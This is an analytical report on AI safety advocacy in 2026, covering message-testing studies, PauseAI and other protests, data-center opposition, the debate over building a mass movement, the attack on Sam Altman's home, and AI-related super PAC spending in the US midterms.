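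The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they changed other things between the rounds. For example, the new script admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a client. Still, the result makes sense. A conservative who distrusts technology executives has no reason to believe what they say about their own products, but can find the break-in persuasive without trusting anyone's predictions.

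### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the outcomes are separated. Believing that a danger is real, worrying about it, supporting a policy and taking action are different outcomes, and a message can change one without changing the others. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

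The studies that compared a message with a control group, or the same people before and after a message, roughly show the limits of the effects. A climate change experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) fits this pattern. They showed 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter in the voice of a person from the future, in some cases the parent's own child.

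| Study and message | Belief or concern | Support for policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: extinction headlines | Rose | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kestin and Soares: talk on extinction | Rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| UC Merced: dates for job losses | Rose slightly | Little change | Not measured |
| Battiston and colleagues: gloomy statement on jobs | More people mentioned job losses | Rose, then faded | No change in willingness to sign |
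| Powdthavee and colleagues: letters from the future | Rose | No detectable change | No detectable change in donations |

Seismic and Social Change Lab ranked messages against each other, while Hoes and Gilardi measured whether messages about extinction raise concern compared with no message at all. Extinction can come last in the rankings and still raise concern. The rankings are more useful for a campaign with one advertisement to place, but somebody deciding whether to mention extinction in a long interview would learn more from the comparison with a control group.

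Even within one study, issues can rank differently on concern and willingness to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that it is the issue most likely to prompt protest. But environmental harm ranked first on Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act. People may find autonomous weapons more frightening than a data center but see less they could do about them.

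Climate researchers have found the same problem with alarming messages. Scientific American describes a study in which "doom and gloom" messages did not change people's beliefs or support for policy, and reduced the effort they put into a task that led to tree planting. Those messages might have seemed successful if the only measure had been how alarmed people felt.

Nationality could explain some of the remaining difference. Messages about jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind messages about the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that American worries about inflation and living costs helped the jobs messages. Nobody seems to have run the same test in both countries.

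### The dispute over leading with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children. People already care about these, so AI would become a more prominent issue, and the public would press politicians for measures that also reduce the larger risks. Britain offers a partial precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, did much to bring about the Online Safety Act, but the act imposed broad duties on online platforms. In early 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the government said it would extend the act to AI chatbots.

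That is still a long way from a law about loss of control. The weakness of the strategy is that people who mobilise against a harm will usually want a remedy for that harm. A town that objects to a data center's water use may be satisfied with a different cooling system, and neither alignment research nor tests for dangerous capabilities would help it. Child safety is probably a better start, because parents may well want outsiders to test chatbots and companies to report incidents. It is unproven whether this overlap with alignment goals is large enough to matter for the most capable models.

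Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, objects to the strategy on moral grounds. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and his main example is evidently Social Change Lab's trial. He expects a flood of one-sided claims about warfare and the environment, followed by bad laws. He compares this to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which he believes led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

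Before the trial, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the blog AI Panic, had already complained that two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, tested messages by age, gender and party. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarised one of her examples, that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) also pointed to a grant from the Future of Life Institute to make the movement's messages more cohesive.

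Ng's description fits Nadel's proposal fairly well, since the proposal listed job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk and aimed to find which would mobilise people. But calling this propaganda is a stretch. Ng says that all the harms he mentions deserve serious attention, and anyone with several true points to make has to choose which to make first. Social Change Lab also stated its purpose on a public website, and Ng could use its results to warn his readers. Ng respects sincere warnings about extinction, but this offers campaigners little, since he is glad that his side "beat it back".

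His point about accuracy is stronger. He thinks the public already has a much worse impression of data centers' environmental effects than the facts justify. His letter gives no figures for this, but if he is right, campaigners could easily exaggerate the harm that did best in Britain. An exaggerated message can score as well as an accurate one on a test that measures only willingness to act.

One safeguard is to check messages before testing them. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit, describes having experts on AI's social effects review its candidate messages and researchers refine them before any survey. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a neutral body like Britain's Climate Outreach, which turns audience research into free advice and trains trusted messengers to use it. Such a body might struggle to stay neutral if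 all its money came from donors who fear extinction. Academic tests also need some care. Battiston's team added about 30 fake signatures to each of its petitions, partly so that respondents would not worry about being identified.

Expert review can catch a false claim but not a concealed motive. A group that campaigns on children's safety because it fears extinction tells the truth about children but omits why it exists. Supporters of a broad coalition and their critics disagree about how much concealment is acceptable, but the experiments suggest that it may not be necessary. The script that Engagious found most effective began with jobs, data centers and children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then said openly that AI might one day threaten humanity by itself. It ended with specific policies, including government tests, incident reports and a kill switch. Conservatives preferred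 these to "more regulation" in general.

In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies could therefore leave out extinction without losing much support. One who wants a halt to superintelligence would have to explain why, and talking about jobs does not explain that. Nobody appears to have tested how people react when they join a campaign about their children and later learn that its founders were mainly afraid of something else.

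## Protest and the case for and against a mass movement

Marches and rallies about AI have mostly been small, whichever harm they focus on. PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing more capable models until there are safeguards and democratic controls, held its first British protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two people came, including the organiser (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

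### Who protests and how many come

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step toward binding international rules. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

In San Francisco, the group Stop the AI Race asks each AI company to promise to pause if all the others do. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company.

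| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI, London | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others, London | About 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

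The March figure comes from Transformer and the September figure from Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. For November, Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives about 1,000, while the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, gives only "hundreds". Both would be roughly right if the crowd was 900.

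In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group claims that its protests double in size every seven months. It imagines a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. On that trend, February's 300 marchers would have become about 700 by late November, so PauseAI is roughly on schedule. But its marches would not reach a million people until the end of 2032. One reader calculated that, on the same trend, a march would attract about 10,000 people in February 2029, by which time the reader thought AI might outperform the best human experts.

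Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days of Jacob Coxon's warning in September. At most one in 20 of them joined the November march in London, though some of the others presumably live far away. Holly Elmore of PauseAI's US branch explains small crowds differently, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Those who do join can be very committed. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) describes PauseAI's September rally in Berlin as one of the first of its kind in Germany.

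Humans First, an American group, puts more effort into town halls and state legislation than into marches, and recruits from both the left and the right. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Alex McCoy, who leads the group's work with the left, is a former Marine who helped organise events for Kamala Harris. His conservative counterpart, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump.

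### Opposition to data centers

Many more people have organised against data centers. By July 2026, local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of AI projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Larger and more precise totals also circulate: more than 800 local groups in 49 states, $156 billion of construction stalled in 2025, and another $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. These are only a rough guide, because the dollar totals can count a three-month delay the same as a cancellation, and the number of groups doesn't show how many people belong to them.

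Opponents of the AI build-out are varied. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes residents packing a recreation center in El Paso, Texas, homeowners shouting down politicians in Festus, Missouri, and conservative farmers fighting a data center in Howell Township, Michigan. Jacobin sees them as the nonpartisan working-class coalition that many on the left have always wanted.

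Residents who oppose data centers mostly object to the effects on their water, electricity bills, landscape and sleep, not to anything concerning alignment. Brookings regards the disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. That may be true, but a planning board can only decide whether to allow the building, and a refusal meets the residents' objections even if the company then builds in the next county.

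Fewer data centers would mean less computing power, and so perhaps slower progress in AI. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, also relies on controlling data centers, but it would put inspectors inside them. If a town refuses a data center, the developer may just build it elsewhere, with nobody checking what runs on its chips.

Some supporters want the opposition to AI data centers to address more than land use. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) proposes taxes on AI computation and a system of AI under public control. It calls the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. These proposals might make the industry fairer, but a publicly owned model could be just as misaligned as a private one.

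### What a movement needs

A protest movement needs a grievance, an organisation, a demand and a target able to grant it. A town that opposes a data center can easily have all four. Its residents dislike the noise, meet in a church hall and ask the planning board to reject the project, which the board can vote to do next month.

Social Change Lab, the British group that ran the trial of messages about AI, has a list of five ingredients. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, it explained why AI safety did not yet have a movement:

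- Grievances: people's complaints about AI were scattered, and most people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them.
- Trigger events: AI had not had its Chernobyl. Such disasters mostly strengthen movements that already exist.
- Leaders and narratives: Geoffrey Hinton's warnings soon dropped out of the news, and nobody had become AI's Greta Thunberg.
- Resources: activists had little money and faced a very rich industry.
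- Political opportunities: some governments were putting pressure on technology companies, but lobbyists and the appeal of AI's benefits stood in the way.

Several of these had changed by autumn 2026. Polls showed large majorities in favour of slowing AI down, the Hugging Face break-in was at least a possible trigger event, and Coxon had reached more than 100 million people. But the marches attracted hundreds of people, or a thousand at most.

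What protesters demand may explain part of this. One of Social Change Lab's own examples of successful resistance is the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, which used AI to assist drone warfare. They wanted Google to leave the project, which Google could do by itself, whereas no single company or government can stop the AI race.

The demand for a conditional promise partly solves this problem, because a chief executive can make one alone and without giving up much. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown, which is close to what protesters had asked for in the spring. There is no evidence that the protests persuaded them. Such a promise commits nobody to anything until everyone has joined, and Mark Zuckerberg was opposed.

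Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement can accommodate many disagreements because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centers and researchers who fear superintelligence share no such goal. She suggests they meet regularly to look for one.

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which succeeded even though the slave trade was deeply embedded in the economy. The precedent offers little hope to people who think AI could kill everyone within a few years, because the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about three decades more.

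### The case for a broad coalition

McCoy thinks good arguments about AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections), claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy told Transformer that the AI safety field can compete only by allying with constituencies that have their own power. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and says the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

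He also thinks that these groups and the people who fear extinction have a common enemy, a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. He calls job losses, surveillance, data centers and harm to children "symptoms" of this underlying problem.

John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, took up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. His main worry is extinction, but he says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". *Transformer* describes a hypothetical family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office and a data center behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman would approach all of them through the worries they already have, and he would rather they hear from their neighbors than from AI researchers.

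McCoy is persuasive about political influence, since a minister can ignore 300 marchers much more easily than a union or a parents' association. He is less persuasive that concentrated power is the underlying problem. One of Transformer's readers objected that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which is a different problem from a few people having too much power. Accountable executives might take fewer risks, but voters can't make a system controllable if nobody knows how.

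Campaigning on issues other than extinction may also be less necessary than it looks. PauseAI's November march drew hundreds of people, although McCoy said that conversations about extinction would not, and its placards included one about the stupidest way to die. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched two weeks later on a wider range of complaints, and PauseAI's march was probably at least as large, even though environmental harm had ranked first and extinction last in Social Change Lab's trial. Two marches are weak evidence, and some people may not have wanted to spend a second Saturday on the same subject. Both marches were much smaller than the data center campaigns combined.

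However, a coalition can bring in people well outside the usual audience for news about AI policy. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that the people its reporter asked at the February march had not been following the latest dispute in the AI industry.

### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht has made the most detailed case against a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that movements are bad at changing their demands, because members tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. But AI safety policy has to change with the technology. He thinks that a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand.

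Members of an AI safety movement also can't tell whether they are succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects an AI safety movement to drift toward causes with more popular appeal, such as general hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little about the main danger.

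Pull The Plug, Extinction Rebellion's partner in December, gives some support to this. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. At least some marchers had broader worries, since their placards read "Stop AI before it stops us".

PauseAI's US branch has a partial defence against capture. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This makes it harder for newcomers to change the group's demand. A pause is also a simple enough demand to outlast technical changes that would make a computing threshold obsolete. But Leicht argues in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, that a pause would not work, though a coordinated slowdown might. If he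 is right, requiring members to agree on a pause also ties PauseAI to the wrong policy.

Leicht also fears that a manufactured movement would discredit existing support for AI regulation. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. He thinks they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If it had come from groups set up by donors who fear extinction, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it.

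Critics now make this accusation. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement founded by effective altruists, who try to do the most good through quantitative reasoning. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, applies the same idea to September's protests. Both outlets are partisan and might have attacked any opposition to the industry. But the accusation is easy to make, because many leading figures in AI safety share donors with the effective altruism movement.

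Leicht later clarified that he opposes building popular engagement strategically, but considers democratic engagement with AI important in itself. The two kinds of engagement can be hard to distinguish. PauseAI UK, for example, began with two volunteers and now has a director and a press operation, but this growth doesn't seem to have made its marchers any less sincere.

Finally, he worries that the public will judge the whole field by its most embarrassing protesters. He accepts research suggesting that radical climate groups can help moderate ones when people see them as clearly distinct, but he doubts that people could tell AI safety groups apart. The field would then lose its reputation for expertise, which he counts among its main assets. McCoy calls this way of thinking "anti-politics".

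Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against sexual abuse images of children, and he would like similar groups for workers and artists. McCoy also wants people to organise around their own concerns, but would bring them into one coalition with those who fear extinction, while Leicht would keep them separate.

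### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Supporters and opponents of a mass movement both worry that AI will become the cause of one party, as climate change has in the United States. De Simone wants to avoid this "at all costs". A veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions writes in *The current AI strategic landscape* that this outcome is almost inevitable. Another Transformer reader pointed out that a purely left-wing movement would not influence a right-wing administration.

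Organisers have therefore tried to recruit from both sides. In March 2026, religious groups, labor unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued shared principles, which the Future of Life Institute announced in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Coxon planned to appear at the same event (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Sanders and Bannon demanded a stop to AI and spoke about data centers, jobs and the risk to the human species, according to *The rise of AI populism* (The Mining Journal, 2026).

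Existential risk evidently had a place in that coalition, despite Leicht's fears. Bannon and Kremer also joined dozens of pastors and regional Trump supporters in asking the government to oversee frontier models, according to The Decoder's *MAGA aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear technology. Their request is closer to alignment than anything the opponents of data centers have asked for, but it is unclear how many people they could mobilise.

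Some progressives will probably decline to join alliances of this kind. Spitfire News criticised a Humans First organiser for praising the AI plans of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had strongly suggested that a child safety bill she sponsored was meant to keep children from becoming transgender. McCoy told a town hall that he had gained "weird bedfellows" in the fight against big AI companies.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the debate over AI is better understood as populists against institutionalists than as humans against machines. If so, AI might divide each party. The blogger Matthew Yglesias doubts that hostility to AI will be a major issue in the 2028 election, although several AI executives have told him privately that they expect it to be.

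The protests are probably too small to have caused the gap between Democrats and Republicans in AP-NORC's September poll. Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax ten days before the poll began, and far more voters will have heard him than have seen a PauseAI protest.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years.

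PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

In 2025, OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence then too.

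If the allegations about the firebomb are true, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive. Somebody who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may see violence against one of them as the lesser evil. Even if that belief were true, the violence wouldn't remove the danger, because OpenAI and its competitors would carry on without Altman, but a frightened young man may not think that far ahead.

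But one case cannot show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely. Millions of people have heard those warnings, and very few have attacked anyone. No one can know whether the attacker would have found another cause if he had never heard of existential risk.

Transformer compares warnings about AI to those of the climate movement. Activists have described climate change as a threat to human existence for decades, without the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such language reliably radicalised people. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who warn about AI often give a much shorter deadline, and they blame a handful of well-known people.

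The reaction to the attack also complicates the argument for talking about everyday harms instead of extinction. People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many of those who celebrated it online came from outside the field. Some internet users had also celebrated the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, which had nothing to do with AI. People can evidently excuse violence out of anger at billionaires, without predictions of extinction, so switching to everyday harms would not necessarily make a movement safer.

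Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, although the suspect had already found PauseAI's chat server and posted there 34 times. Posting in a chat server is very different from attending meetings with colleagues who might notice that something is wrong.

Campaigners have more control over their own statements. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, but it has little control over strangers who only use its chat server.

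## How public concern reaches legislators

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, but the biggest march against AI drew about a thousand people. Marches would be unnecessary if politicians simply did what most voters wanted. Political scientists have long argued about how far they do, and the answer affects whether advocates should try to persuade voters, officials or both.

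### Whether popular policies become law

The best-known evidence is discouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking Americans about it, using polls from 1981 to 2002. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income Americans, those at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

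Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income people, considered alone, predicted policy fairly well. This effect almost disappeared once the analysis included affluent people and interest groups, with the coefficient falling from 0.64 to 0.03. A proposal had roughly a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income people supported it. The chance rose from 18 percent when one in five affluent people supported a proposal to 45 percent when four in five did.

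But middle-income and affluent people usually want the same policies, so it is hard to tell which group politicians listen to. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time. Their advantage was clearer when they wanted new policies. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle-income group favoured.

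In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that these data cannot show that politicians ignore middle-income people. He finds that the result depends heavily on how researchers correct for errors in measuring opinion, and that Gilens and Page's correction was probably too large. He also rejects Gilens's earlier method of looking only at policies on which rich and poor people disagreed.

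A reader of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog gave a simple example of how that method can go wrong. Suppose politicians give rich and poor people equal weight. One policy has the support of 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich, and another has the reverse. Average support is 50 percent for both, so they have the same chance of passing. Anyone who looked only at these two policies would conclude that the views of the poor made no difference, even though they counted for half.

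When Enns treats the public as a single group, its opinion predicts policy about as well as the positions of business groups do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, Gelman (2026) suggested to him that rich people still seem to rule. Enns agreed that the very rich probably have far more influence, but said that the data do not cover them. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in California might make between them. The data therefore provide little information about people like the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who gave $25 million to influence elections on AI.

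Gilens and Page found that when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. This is the most useful number in the research for AI campaigners, and the dispute does not affect it. At that rate, independent safety standards for AI have slightly less than an even chance of being adopted within four years, which is a long time for anyone who shares Segerie's fear of a catastrophe within a few years. The same bias toward the status quo helps campaigners when they oppose a change, such as the ban on state AI laws that they fought in 2025.

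In the LessWrong post *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman gives examples of popular policies that stalled. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still prohibits it. The embargo on Cuba also remains in place, although more Americans have opposed than supported it since 1999. He concludes that Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws unless its members risk losing re-election by ignoring the issue.

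### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's thesis in his 2011 book, quoted by Morgan and Ibsen in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Politicians defer to industry's experts and settle the rules with them in private when few voters are following an issue, but doing so risks losing votes when many are.

Public attention is limited, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) says that people with little money can win on an issue by getting the media to cover it. *American Affairs* describes supporting evidence from Mark Smith, who studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber is one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, but it tended to lose unless the public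 agreed with it. This partly reflects the issues it chose, because businesses tend to unite over the large questions that voters also notice. A single company seeking a small exemption may do much better.

Culpepper adds that business is weaker when divided. After the financial crisis, once British banks realised that reform was coming, each worried about its own position, which let the government play them off against one another. The AI industry is divided too, since Anthropic and people from OpenAI have funded opposing sides in elections.

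It is less clear whether AI still counts as quiet politics. Data centers do not, but a voter who follows every planning meeting about a data center may never hear about a clause on how long outside testers get with a new model. Industry could therefore lose the public argument over data centers and still write the testing clause. Advocates who want that clause to be strict need someone present when officials draft it.

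### Persuading officials one at a time

Segerie, who wants more advocates in those rooms, describes four levels of belief among policymakers:

- Level 0: they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: they actively push for measures against it.
- Level 3: they keep pushing even when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

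Segerie says his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below even Level 0. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached it. Child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the last G7 meeting before he wrote. The ministerial declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence. Segerie places those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3. One of them appears to be Republican senator Josh Hawley, who joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing mandatory tests for loss of control while his own party's administration favored the opposite approach.

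Segerie also says that the number has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was a handful. These figures are inconsistent. If a handful means five, an increase to 40 is three doublings in about 40 months, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe only the latest part of the period. At that rate, the count would include every member of Congress within two years, compared with about four years at the slower rate. The count predates the November elections, which removed dozens of members, so some of the 40 may not be in the next Congress.

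Industry meets policymakers far more often than civil society or academics do. Segerie cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

Segerie expects little from any single meeting. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation. Segerie infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, achieves almost nothing by itself. The comparison is loose, because an official's job includes learning about policy and a voter's does not. An advocate also needs to persuade far fewer officials than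 voters.

A few campaigners can be enough to bring public concern about AI to legislators. According to Segerie, one member of staff at the campaign group ControlAI, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament. They publicly signed ControlAI's statement on the risks of superintelligence, and a series of parliamentary hearings on the subject followed. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign. Segerie calls ControlAI's approach the "outsider game", but it combines insider and outsider routes, because voters can later hold politicians to a statement they signed publicly.

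An opposition member can sign a statement about superintelligence without upsetting anybody who matters to her career, so signing puts her at Level 1 or perhaps Level 2. Hearings matter more because they take up a committee's time and put evidence on the record, but neither signatures nor hearings oblige a government to act. Segerie briefly describes the Canadian campaign and concludes that "it seems to work", which is fair if the aim was to get politicians talking.

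### The money in the 2026 midterms

American advocates on both sides have tried to give politicians a stronger incentive. The first large network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the network was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished its industry's critics and rewarded its friends in 2024.

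Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, though Sledge reports that the company has barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026 and came second. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, so Stan may be counting some allied groups.

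The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million to help replace one candidate who favoured AI safety with another. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth organisation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But Encode supports regulation, and $15 million of friendly advertising would also have helped to make Bores known. The defeat doesn't reflect well on Public First either, because its candidate lost with almost twice as much money behind him as against him.

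The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two fifths of it on Bores. After that they became cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates in seats that were safe for their party.

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. News reports often put "crypto and AI" spending at $250 million, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The largest loss was the $64 million that crypto groups spent to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. White also shows that safe seats made Fairshake's record look better, since its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was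 the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), groups in favour of AI regulation spent $44.4 million and those against it spent $27.9 million. The advocates of regulation had more money in this election largely because part of the industry was on their side, although McCoy of Humans First had said that good arguments about AI safety would never match the industry's money. The advocates' allies included Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which mainly attacked politicians they considered too friendly to AI companies.

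| Group | Results in notable general election races |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost in South Carolina (Senate), Montana and North Carolina; won in Florida |
| Public First's Democrats | Four out of four won |
| Public First's Republicans | One out of five won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | All ten politicians they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where it spent an estimated $3.2 million to $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans had expected to keep.

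Public First's results show why it is hard to credit the money for wins. Its aims were the same throughout, but it won every race in the table in which it backed a Democrat and nearly always lost when it backed a Republican. The candidate's party evidently mattered much more than the network's support. Even the win of its one successful Republican, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, is hard to credit to Public First. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

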